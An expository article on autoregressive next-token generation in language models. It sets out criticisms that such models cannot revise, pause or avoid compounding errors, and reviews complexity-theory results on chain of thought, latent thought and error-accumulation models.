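# Token-by-token generation and its limits as a model of language model reasoning

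## How a language model writes text, and what critics say is missing

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such networks. In nearly all of them, the network produces a word or part of a word, a program adds it to the text, and the network processes the longer text to produce the next piece. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes autoregressive models as having dominated the field for the last half-decade. Sander Dieleman, a Google DeepMind researcher who has worked on a rival method, writes in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) that modern language models are "by and large" autoregressive.

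Critics argue that reasoning must involve more than this procedure. The best known is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 and now chairs AMI Labs, a company building an alternative. A person working on a hard problem can stop, think ahead and cross things out, but the loop of adding one piece after another has no obvious place for these steps. How much this matters depends on which part of the procedure a critic has in mind.

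### Tokens, probabilities and the chain rule

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way of making them, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran give the example of the string abcababc. The most frequent pair, ab, becomes a new symbol d, which shortens the string to dcddc. Then dc becomes e, leaving ede. On a large body of English, the same method starts with about a hundred distinct characters and builds a vocabulary of some ten thousand tokens, in which most common words have their own token.

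To extend a text, the network makes one forward pass, a single run over everything written so far. The pass ends in a list of numbers, h, that encodes the text up to that point. Every token v in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, e, which the network learned in training. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives the token a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) gives the standard formula, where x is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written:

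$$p(y_t = v \mid y_{<t}, x) = \frac{\exp(h_t^{\top} e_v / \gamma)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(h_t^{\top} e_{v'} / \gamma)}$$

The number γ is the temperature, which sets how strongly the procedure favours high scores. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At 0.5 they are 88% and 12%, and at 2 they are 62% and 38%.

A program then draws one token according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and starts the next forward pass. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end. Once written, a token stays fixed and affects every token after it, which is called commitment.

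Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole text:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The probability of the three-token text "the cat sat" is the probability of "the", times that of "cat" after "the", times that of "sat" after "the cat". If these are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.2, the product is 0.0001. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly for every distribution over texts, including the distribution of texts that careful people write after long thought. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the most tempting defence of next-token prediction, because it means that for any distribution, some next-token predictor reproduces it perfectly. But the rule guarantees only that such a predictor exists. A network of practical size may be unable to compute it, and training may fail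 to find it.

### Four choices under one name

"Next-token prediction" can refer to the training objective, the factorisation, the left-to-right order or the sampling procedure. A criticism of one of these often does not apply to the others.

The training objective, the quantity that engineers adjust the network to increase, is usually the sum of the log-probabilities that the network gives to each token of a real text, given the real tokens before it. In this method, called teacher forcing, the real text supplies the prefix at every position, whatever the network itself would have written. Dieleman points out that the transformer, the standard network design, can process all positions of a text in parallel during this training, which made the method extremely scalable. However, the network learns from prefixes free of its own mistakes and later has to continue from prefixes that contain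 them. Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on distinguishing training from generation because they fail differently. A program that checks the output may correct mistakes a good predictor makes during generation, but it can't help if training has produced a bad predictor.

The autoregressive factorisation expresses the probability of a text as a product of one-token probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. One alternative treats every token as independent of the others, which makes calculation easy but produces poor text. Diffusion language models refine a whole block of text over several passes, dividing the work by noise level instead of by position. The autoregressive product makes the next token's probability easy to compute, but some other quantities require far more computation. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability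 that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". Computing it exactly requires a sum over every possible text with that ending, which has nearly 10^400 terms for a text of a hundred tokens and a vocabulary of ten thousand.

The chain rule lets one factorise the probability of a text in any order, even from the last token to the first, and remain exact. Existing models follow the natural time order of the text, as *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) notes, and this choice can make an easy task hard. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives an example. A program picks two large random primes, multiplies them, and writes a document that gives the product and then its prime factors. The program runs quickly, but an autoregressive model that matched its output would have to write the product and then factor it. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers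 assume, the output distribution of any efficient model is at least 0.99 away from the program's, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. If the document instead gives the primes first, it carries the same information, but the model only has to multiply two numbers already in the text.

The sampling procedure uses the model's probabilities to choose each token. It can draw at the given odds, lower the temperature, or always take the most probable token. Always taking the most probable token may not produce the most probable text. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, while token B has a probability of 0.4 and one continuation with a probability of 0.9. The procedure picks A, and each text that follows has a probability of 0.06, while the text through B has a probability of 0.36. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that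 finding the most probable complete text can be hard even when each step is easy to compute.

One trained network can also generate text by more than one procedure. Google DeepMind made its diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, by further training an autoregressive model, Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma can still write token by token, with only minor losses in quality.

### A sum with the answer first

Google's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) compares the two models on a prompt for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and concise reasoning after it. In the usual order, 111 + 10 is 121, the square root is 11, subtracting 3 leaves 8, and 7 × 8 is 56. Since 9² is 81, the result is 56 − 81 = −25.

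Gemma 4 had to answer right after the prompt, before any of these intermediate results were in the text, and it wrote −1. It then worked through six numbered steps correctly and arrived at −25. It could not overwrite the −1 at the top, so it appended a correction giving −25 as the correct answer. "Revise" can mean either replacing earlier text or correcting it by adding more text, and only the second was possible here.

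DiffusionGemma begins with a block of 256 random tokens and can change any of them on each pass. At first it too gave a high probability to −1. The next pass produced −15, and the model settled on −25 after five passes in total. The answer could still change while the model generated the working below it, so later tokens could influence earlier ones.

The comparison is cleaner than most because the two models share an origin, but it is a single example that Google's team chose to show the advantages of its design. The team also switched off thinking mode in both models, so neither wrote out its intermediate reasoning, or chain of thought, before the answer. With thinking mode on, or with a prompt that asked for the working first, Gemma 4 could have written "56 − 81" before it needed the result. The diffusion version performs worse overall than the Gemma 4 model it came from, which the team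 attributes partly to a short training run and an emphasis on speed.

Gemma 4 did worse on another puzzle in the same report. A frog crosses a 25-foot pond in hops of exactly 5 feet, and a lily pad at 20 feet sends it back to the 5-foot mark. Asked whether the frog can reach the 25-foot pad, Gemma 4 answered yes, explained why this is impossible, and stopped without withdrawing the yes. DiffusionGemma also favoured "Yes" at the start but changed to "No" within six passes. An autoregressive model can therefore append a correction, but it does not always do so.

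### What the critics claim

The general complaint about token-by-token writing is that the model cannot revise, that it cannot pause, that its errors pile up with length, and that nothing ties its text to the world. These are four separate claims, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the others.

Diffusion researchers are the most critical of autoregressive models' inability to revise earlier tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) explains that each token in an autoregressive model depends on all the earlier ones and cannot influence them, while a diffusion model can alter any token in its block. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* treats this as the main structural weakness of autoregressive models, since an early mistake may spread through all the reasoning that follows. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the same limitation but acknowledges that autoregressive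 models have still achieved state-of-the-art results. Bachmann and Nagarajan answer the criticism by noting that a program around the model can check the text, back up and try a different token, and that a chain of thought can imitate backtracking within the text.

The claim that a model cannot pause comes mostly from LeCun. In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he pointed out that the computation behind an answer is the size of the network times the number of tokens, whether the question is simple, complicated or impossible to answer. People, by contrast, spend longer on harder problems. Jason Eisner's group at Johns Hopkins University had already given the idea a mathematical form in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021). A standard model does only a polynomial amount of computation for each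 token, meaning an amount that grows at a moderate rate with the length of the text. It therefore cannot represent distributions whose next-token probabilities need more computation than this.

The usual reply to LeCun follows from his own arithmetic. If computation grows with the number of tokens, a model that writes a chain of thought before it answers computes more. LeCun accepts that this has some effect, but in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in LeCun's company, he calls it a "very, very inefficient way" of getting these systems to approach reasoning.

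LeCun also argues that if every token has a small, independent chance of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, the chance that the answer is correct shrinks exponentially with its length. In his Harvard slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he concludes from this that autoregressive models are "doomed". In the podcast he was more careful and called independence "a very strong assumption". In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), Brando Miranda of Stanford accepts the algebra but disputes the premise that errors are constant, independent and cannot be corrected. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the argument also assumes training has produced an accurate next-token predictor, which may not be true for some tasks that require looking ahead.

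A separate criticism is that language models lack grounding in the physical world. LeCun told an audience at Brown University in April 2026 that language systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and that almost none can predict the outcomes of their actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He argues that people don't write down what everyone learns as an infant, so this knowledge is missing from the text that models learn from.

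He backs this with an estimate of how much a four-year-old has seen. The estimate is about 10^15 bytes in the Harvard slides, fifty times the text that a language model trains on, but about 10^14 bytes in Gamble's interview, roughly as much as the text. Most of the drop comes from assuming that each optic nerve fibre carries one byte a second instead of ten. Since the amounts may well be equal, the argument has to rest on the kind of data a child gets.

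Adam Brown, a physicist at Google, disagreed with LeCun in a debate reported by The Decoder. Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, where a simple rule applied on a huge scale produces complex abilities, and pointed to models solving Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. LeCun has since accepted some of this argument. The 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning and math among the things autoregressive models do badly, but he later told Gamble that coding and mathematics are exceptions, because the reasoning there consists of manipulating symbols.

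Grounding also has little to do with writing from left to right, since a diffusion model trained on the same text would lack it too. LeCun proposes changing what a model learns from and what it predicts.

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Proofs can establish what a network computes per token, under stated assumptions. Controlled experiments isolate one ability with purpose-built tasks, and tests of trained models measure how often they fail to correct an early mistake. Researchers examine network internals for signs that a model prepares later words before it produces earlier ones. Comparisons with diffusion models, repeated sampling and outside tools each change one part of the procedure, while deployed systems show what the parts achieve together.

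## Theory: computation per token and what intermediate steps add

The chain rule guarantees that a perfect next-token predictor exists, but it doesn't limit how much computation that predictor needs. A short program may print a text quickly even though nobody could compute the probability of the next token from the tokens already printed.

### A product and its factors

The program described earlier prints the product of two random primes before the primes themselves, for instance "3233, 53, 61". This order requires no extra computation because the program holds 53 and 61 in memory before it prints anything. A language model has no private memory of this kind. The software that runs it stores results from earlier forward passes, but those results depend only on the text so far, so they save time without adding information. After generating "3233", the model therefore has to factor it to produce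 the primes.

Dividing by each prime in turn finds 53 on the sixteenth try. No known method on an ordinary computer would factor a product of two 300-digit primes in a useful time. A fast model that matched the program's documents would make this possible, because anyone could start a document with the product, let the model continue, and read off the factors.

Could a model come close by favouring products that happen to be easy? Let there be N equally likely products. The model writes product i with probability $a_i$ and then gives its factors correctly with probability $p_i$. The probability that the model's distribution and the program's have in common is at most

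$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\left(a_i p_i, \frac{1}{N}\right) \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sqrt{\frac{a_i p_i}{N}} \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i}$$

The first step holds because the smaller of two numbers never exceeds the square root of their product. The second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the $a_i$ add up to at most 1. The quantity under the last square root is the model's success rate at factoring a random product. If that rate is one in ten thousand, the two distributions share at most a hundredth of their probability.

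The model can avoid the difficulty by first writing the primes in a hidden draft, but only when it chooses the problem itself. If a user supplies 3233 and asks for its factors, no reordering helps, and the model has to factor the number like any other program.

### Formulas followed by their solutions

Lin and colleagues generalized this kind of example into a theorem. Their texts consist of a logical formula followed by values for its variables that make it true. For example, two combinations of values for a, b and c satisfy the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)", namely 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 0. The other six fail. Checking a proposed solution is quick because each bracket needs to be checked only once.

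To write such a text from left to right, a model must give the right probability to the first value after the formula. If all solutions are equally likely, the probability that this value is 1 is the share of solutions in which a is 1, here one of two. Three variables have eight combinations to try, but 300 have about 2 × 10^90, and no known method avoids an exponential search on every formula.

Even a much weaker requirement is too strong. Suppose a model only had to give nonzero probability to correct formula-and-solution pairs and zero to all others. Given any formula, someone could pick a value with nonzero probability at each step and check the result at the end. This would find a solution if one exists, so a failed check would mean the formula has none. The procedure takes one forward pass per variable, so a fast model would yield a fast method for every formula. The argument still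 holds even though a softmax never returns exactly zero. If a model put even 1% of its probability on correct solutions, drawing 500 samples and checking each would miss with a probability below 1%.

The theorem therefore rests on an assumption about how hard it is to decide whether a formula has a solution. This problem is among the hardest in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The class P/poly contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with the help of stored advice. The advice may depend on the input's length in any way, but its size can grow only polynomially with that length. Trained weights are a form of such advice. Lin and colleagues assume that NP is not contained in P/poly. Under this assumption, no amount of data or training computation produces an autoregressive model that separates the correct pairs from the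 incorrect ones at every length, unless its parameters grow faster than any polynomial.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It implies that any given family of models fails on some formulas, but it does not establish how common those formulas are.

Lin and colleagues consider three alternatives, each with a drawback. One is an energy-based model, which gives a whole text a single score instead of next-token probabilities. Such a model can easily score a formula paired with a solution, because it only has to check the solution. Generating a text is hard, because turning scores into probabilities requires a sum over all possible texts. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares normalizing at each token to paying in instalments, and normalizing over whole texts to a single balloon payment. With a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens and a text of a hundred tokens, an autoregressive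 model computes a million scores, while an energy-based model needs a sum over every possible text of that length.

A latent-variable autoregressive model writes extra tokens that the reader never sees. It could first write a hidden solution, then build a visible formula that the solution satisfies, and then write the solution again. Sampling a text still takes little computation, but finding the probability of a given visible text takes a lot, because every hidden draft that could have led to it contributes to the total. A reasoning model that hides its chain of thought is one such model.

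A lookup model stores the answers. It can score and draw texts quickly, but its storage has to grow exponentially with their length.

### One pass through a fixed number of layers

Lin and colleagues allow any polynomial amount of computation per token. A transformer is more restricted because it sends the text through the same number of layers regardless of the input's length or the question's difficulty.

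Theorists describe this limit with circuits, networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how many operations must happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant and whose size grows polynomially as the input grows, using gates that compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority" over any number of inputs.

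*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that a transformer answering in one pass stays inside TC⁰. The usual proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit and then joins the circuits. Attention, the central operation in a layer, requires majority gates because each position takes a weighted average of information from the positions before it. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the joined circuit. The proof assumes that the network stores its numbers with about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens, which is enough to tell the positions apart and comes to about 20 bits for a million tokens.

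With a fixed number of bits, the network is limited to the smaller class AC⁰, which lacks majority gates. Such a network cannot compute whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones.

TC⁰ is weak only by the standards of complexity theory, since it contains multiplication, division and sorting. It appears not to include long computations in which each step depends on the result of the last.

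### Composing permutations, one line at a time

Consider five cups in a row, labelled A to E, and a list of instructions for rearranging them: swap the first two, move the first cup to the end, swap the first two again, reverse the row. Written out, the rows are:

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the first to the end | A C D E B |
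| Swap the first two | C A D E B |
| Reverse | B E D A C |

The order of the instructions matters. Moving the first cup to the end before swapping gives C B D E A, while swapping first gives A C D E B. A network therefore cannot find the answer just by counting how often each instruction occurs, as it could if it were adding numbers.

Merging neighbouring pairs of instructions into single rearrangements, then merging the results in the same way, is faster than going down the list. A list of 64 instructions takes six rounds, and a list twice as long takes one more. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth that grows in this way. Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a fixed number of rounds sufficed for lists of every length, TC⁰ would equal NC¹, and most complexity theorists believe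 that it does not.

With a chain of thought, the model works through the list one instruction at a time. It writes the first new row into the text. For each later row, it only has to find the latest row and the next instruction, then apply the instruction to the row. Each step is shallow and as difficult as the last. Because the text holds the result between steps, the number of operations the model can perform in sequence grows with the number of tokens.

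Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task in three ways. One group learned only the final answer, a number from 1 to 5, and mostly reached about 20% accuracy, no better than guessing. A second group learned to write the intermediate results before the answer. A third group, the control, had to predict the same intermediate results during training but could not read them back as input. Only the second group solved the task well. Since the control group had received the same information about the task, this supports the explanation that the written steps add computation.

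To measure this, the team gave the networks the correct chain instead of letting them write their own. It then computed the probability that a network would predict every token in that chain. This tests each step strictly but does not measure what a network does after it makes a mistake.

### Tokens as gates and as a tape

Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing T steps. Their example is a circuit with two inputs, in which gate 3 applies "not" to input 1 and gate 4 applies "and" to input 2 and gate 3. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for gate 3 and then 1 for gate 4. The position in the text determines which gate comes next and where its inputs are. Attention fetches the two values, the rest of the layer computes the gate, and the model writes the result as a token. The next pass receives that token as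 input, so it does not need extra layers to recompute the earlier gate.

This construction encodes the circuit in the network's position information, so each input length needs a different network. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) remove this requirement in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, where they prove that one transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, generating one token per machine step.

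A Turing machine reads and rewrites symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. An autoregressive model simulating the machine cannot overwrite a token, so its text has to serve as a log of every write and move. Suppose the machine writes 0 in cell 7 at step 12 and replaces it with 1 at step 40. Both entries stay in the log. When the machine returns to cell 7 at step 55, the network adds up all the moves so far to find the machine's position, then finds the latest entry for that cell and reads 1.

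This result bears on the complaint that a language model cannot revise what it has written. The restriction does not reduce what the model can compute, because a later entry can replace an earlier one in the computation even though both stay in the text. The network does have to find the right entry every time in a log that keeps growing. The proof also assumes slight changes to the standard transformer, such as having each position attend only to the tokens before it, not to itself.

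### What a longer chain buys

The power of a transformer with a chain of thought depends on how the length of the chain grows with the input length n.

| Length of the chain | What the transformer can decide | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ | Li and colleagues |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can decide | Merrill and Sabharwal |
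| About n² | Whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can decide | Kolaitis and Sengupta |

A chain of logarithmic length adds no computational power because there are so few possible chains. For an input of a thousand tokens, the chain has about ten steps. With two possible tokens at each step, ten steps allow 1,024 chains. A circuit of fixed depth can check all of them in parallel and keep the one the network would have written.

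With a chain as long as the input, a model can simulate a finite-state machine, which reads its input from left to right and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The cups are an example with 120 states, one for each order. The model writes down the state after each symbol, which takes n steps for an input of n symbols.

With polynomially many steps, transformers can decide exactly the problems in P, which theorists normally count as the efficiently computable ones. LeCun's limit, the product of network size and number of tokens, is therefore less restrictive than it sounds if the chain may grow polynomially. A chain of this length lifts the TC⁰ limit, but the theorem of Lin and colleagues still applies, because polynomially many passes that each take polynomial time still take polynomial time in total. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through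 a large model is probably impractical, since n² steps for an input of ten thousand tokens would already mean generating a hundred million tokens.

### Thinking without writing

A model can also repeat its computation without producing words, which is called latent thought. The network passes its internal lists of numbers back to itself and writes a token only when it has finished. Coconut feeds the final list of numbers in as if it were the next token, while a looped transformer sends the lists for all positions through the same layers again.

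In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) represent a computation as a graph with a node for every intermediate result. A chain of thought writes one node at a time, so its length is proportional to the number of nodes. Latent thought can compute all the nodes at the same depth together, so it needs only as many rounds as the graph is deep. Merging 64 permutations in pairs, for example, takes 63 merges, which a chain writes one by one but latent thought can do in six rounds. However, the latent model has to be large enough to hold all the results of a round at once, while the network that writes a chain can stay small.

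Their experiments fit this closely. On lists of 64 permutations, the looped transformer was 0.8% accurate with four loops, the rate for guessing among 120 possibilities, and 100% accurate with six. Chain of thought was 0.8% accurate with 16 written steps and 100% accurate with 32. On arithmetic expressions, four loops reached 99.4%, while 64 written steps reached 82.5%. But latent thought did worse at computing how many edits turn one string into another, where eight loops reached 90.7% and 64 written steps reached 94.8%.

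Comparing the number of loops with the number of written steps favours loops, because each loop processes the whole text again while each written step processes one new token. Xu and Sato defend the comparison by arguing that a loop and a written step take about the same time. They say modern hardware does a loop's parallel work efficiently, while token-by-token generation spends much of its time waiting for memory.

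Written steps have an advantage over latent thought because sampling them supplies random choices. To estimate how many solutions a formula has, for example, a model with a chain of thought can write down random values, check them, repeat, and report the share that worked. Latent thought, as Xu and Sato define it, is deterministic until it writes an output token, so it lacks this source of randomness. They prove that chains of thought can approximate some counts and distributions that latent thought cannot, provided that randomised approximate counting is more powerful than the deterministic kind, which nobody has proved.

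In a test on colouring the points of a graph so that neighbours differ, the written version spread its answers more evenly over the valid colourings than the looped version, which concentrated on fewer of them. The gap comes from the written version's randomness, so the theorem would not cover a latent model that also received random numbers.

### How short a chain can be

Long chains of thought take a lot of computation, so engineers would like to shorten them. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some problems they can be shortened only so far. The proof applies to a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends only to the highest-scoring position, whereas real transformers take a weighted average over many positions.

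Their simplest case is parity, which is whether a string of N bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The proof fixes some of the input bits so that they draw the attention of every head. Each token that the network then produces depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits, so a chain much shorter than the input depends on only a small part of them. Fixing that part as well determines the whole chain and the answer, although many bits are still free. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the answer is wrong for some strings. To be correct on every string, the chain must therefore grow in proportion to N.

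The same method gives a lower bound on chain length, proportional to the length of the input, for computing the middle digit of a product and the median of a list. It gives a similar bound for finding routes through a graph. A chain of meaningless dots would have to grow faster than any polynomial to compute parity, so it does far worse than a chain that records results. For multiplication, the school method takes about N² steps, but Amiri and colleagues construct a chain of about N log N steps, close to the minimum.

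They also trained transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 bits. The networks still succeeded when the chain recorded only every second or third running result, but failed when it skipped more. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini likewise wrote chains whose length grew at least in proportion to the length of the input.

These bounds do not rely on any unproven conjecture, but they depend on the simplified form of attention. It is still unknown whether a more realistic transformer could learn to solve the same problems with much shorter chains.

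### Representing a solution and learning it

These theorems all concern what a transformer can compute under some setting of its weights, but training may never reach that setting. Parity, for example, lies in TC⁰, and theorists have constructed transformers that solve it in one pass, yet networks trained to answer at once do badly on long strings. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to the problem's sensitivity, meaning that flipping any single bit changes the answer. Earlier work by Hahn and Rofin found that weights for such functions occupy very narrow valleys in the training objective, which gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to miss. When the network writes out intermediate steps, each new result depends on only two bits, the last result and the next input, and the difficulty largely disappears.

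Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that gradient descent finds the step-by-step solution when a one-layer transformer is trained on state-tracking problems like the cups problem, with the intermediate states supplied. They say this is the first such proof for a problem outside TC⁰, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

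How well the learned method works on problems longer than those in training depends on the type of problem. If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as with a six-position dial, a network trained on short problems can solve far longer ones. With permutations acting on a single object, it can only solve problems up to a constant multiple of the training length. Of the permutations of five objects, 24 send object 2 to place 4, so attention spreads across many instructions that look relevant. It helped to train the network in rounds, each time on its own solutions to problems twice as long as before.

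The setting differs greatly from that of a large language model. The model has one layer and no information about word positions, and its training examples spell out every step. The result shows that training can find such a solution, but it provides little evidence about whether ordinary training on web text does.

The circuit results also describe inputs that grow without limit, while every real model has a maximum length. Merging a million permutations in pairs takes 20 rounds, so a network with several dozen layers has enough depth in principle, if it is wide enough and learns to merge them this way. The TC⁰ limit also does not explain why Gemma 4 wrote −1 when it had to answer a short sum before working it out, because the sum is a small problem of fixed size and a transformer can store the answers to such problems. The theorems explain why written steps help as problems get longer,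 but not why a model fails on a particular question.

### Which assumptions are still open

Several of these results rest on conjectures, and in autumn 2026 AI systems proved several long-standing conjectures in complexity theory. The closest to this subject is VP ≠ VNP, the conjecture that circuits built from additions and multiplications cannot compute the permanent of a large matrix with polynomially many gates (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The permanent is the determinant without the minus signs, and small circuits can compute the determinant. Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs on the same day in November. Both show that the number of gates must grow faster than any polynomial, though the bound is less than exponential.

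Theorists have long regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, but proving it does not settle P ≠ NP. It covers only circuits that add and multiply, while general computers and transformers that round their numbers can do other things. Varun Kanade of Oxford said the classical P versus NP problem still needs new mathematical methods, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project in which AI agents were working on P versus NP in late November without an answer. Maier notes that theorists have proved three barriers, each ruling out a whole family of techniques.

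The theorem of Lin and colleagues therefore remains conditional. A proof of P ≠ NP would not make it unconditional, because it needs the stronger statement that NP is not contained in P/poly. The factoring example is also conditional, because factoring would be easy if P equalled NP, so a proof that factoring is hard would also prove P ≠ NP.

The claim that one pass cannot compose long lists of permutations depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a separate conjecture about much weaker circuits. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026 that nobody had even ruled out TC⁰ = P, and the autumn's proofs about arithmetic circuits do not address it. AC⁰ has been proved weaker than TC⁰, because AC⁰ circuits cannot compute majority.

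One of the new results affects a detail of the theory. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that chains proportional to the input cannot handle every context-free language, the kind with nested brackets used in programming, unless a computer can parse all such languages in roughly n² time. The best parsers they cite take about as long as multiplying two n-by-n matrices. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI proved that the exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, which would have reduced parsing time to roughly n² and removed the obstacle. At 9/4 these parsers remain too slow, although a parser that does not rely on matrix multiplication could still be fast enough.

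## The error accumulation argument and how it has been tested

LeCun's objection that errors pile up with length has a simple mathematical form. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones for good, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If the error rate e is 1% per token, the probability that an answer is still correct halves about every 69 tokens, or two or three sentences. At 0.1%, it halves about every 693 tokens. A 2,000-token answer has an even chance of being correct when e is about one in 2,900. LeCun used the argument in a debate in March 2023 and was still using it in September 2025. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, quotes his slides from a seminar that month, in which he calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

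*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same algebra. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is ln s / ln p. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the task it can complete half the time about ten times as long. Even taken at face value, the formula sets a limit that rises as models improve, so the claim that they are "doomed" also requires the per-step error rate e to stop falling.

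### What the formula assumes

The three premises that Miranda disputes, a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery, affect the result in different ways.

For a given average error rate within a single task, the chance of completing every step is highest when the rate is constant. If each of 100 steps has a 1% error rate, the chance of completing them all is 37%. If 99 steps never fail and one always does, the average is still 1%, but the chance is zero.

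When errors cluster in certain answers, a model can be correct far more often than the formula (1 − e)^n predicts, where e is the average error rate per token and n is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its prompts and has an error rate of 2% per token on the other half. The average error rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that the model answers 0.004% of prompts correctly at 1,000 tokens. The model in fact answers at least half of them correctly at any length.

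Whether the assumption about recovery holds depends on what counts as an error. In the sum described earlier, Gemma 4 wrote −1 at the top of its answer and later added that the correct answer was −25. A grader would mark this wrong based on the first number but accept it based on the conclusion.

The argument treats errors as both frequent and permanent, but these properties come from two different meanings of "leaving the set of correct answers." The phrase could mean that no continuation can still end in a correct answer. Such errors are permanent by definition, but hardly any token in a chain of thought is one, because the model can nearly always append a correction. Alternatively, e could be the rate of ordinary mistakes. These are much more common, but whether models recover from them has to be tested experimentally.

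### A model with recovery

Miranda proposes an alternative in which the text is either on track or off track at each token and can move in both directions. Let a be the probability of leaving the track and b the probability of returning. A text that starts on track is on track after n tokens with probability

$$P_n = \frac{b}{a+b} + \frac{a}{a+b}\,(1-a-b)^n$$

If b is zero, this reduces to LeCun's formula. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the probability that a text is on track is 94% after 10 tokens and settles at about 91% within 50, because the share of texts leaving the track at each token (0.01 × 0.91) then equals the share returning (0.1 × 0.09). Without recovery, the probability after 1,000 tokens is (0.99)^1000, or about 0.00004. Even if b is only 0.001, the probability levels off at 9% instead of falling to zero.

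However, the chance that a text has never left the track is still (0.99)^n. The two-state chain therefore suits tasks where only the result matters, such as a calculation with a single answer, while LeCun's formula suits tasks where one wrong step makes the whole attempt fail, such as a list of moves that a program plays back. Miranda suggests fitting both curves to the success rates of a model that works with a verifier, such as a proof checker, but has not reported results.

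### An older bound from imitation learning

Robotics researchers met the same problem when they trained machines to copy an expert. A machine that learns to drive by copying a good human driver sees only the situations that driver gets into during training. Once it drifts towards the edge of the road, it faces a situation its training never covered and may make further mistakes.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded this effect in 2010. Suppose a learner imitating an expert makes mistakes at an average rate ε in the situations the expert meets, and that a mistake can spoil every later step. Over T steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because a longer run has more chances for a mistake and more steps for each mistake to spoil. If the mistakes are spread evenly at a rate of 0.1%, the expected number is at most about 5 in 100 steps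 and 20 in 200. The general bound is twice as high because the mistakes might all come early.

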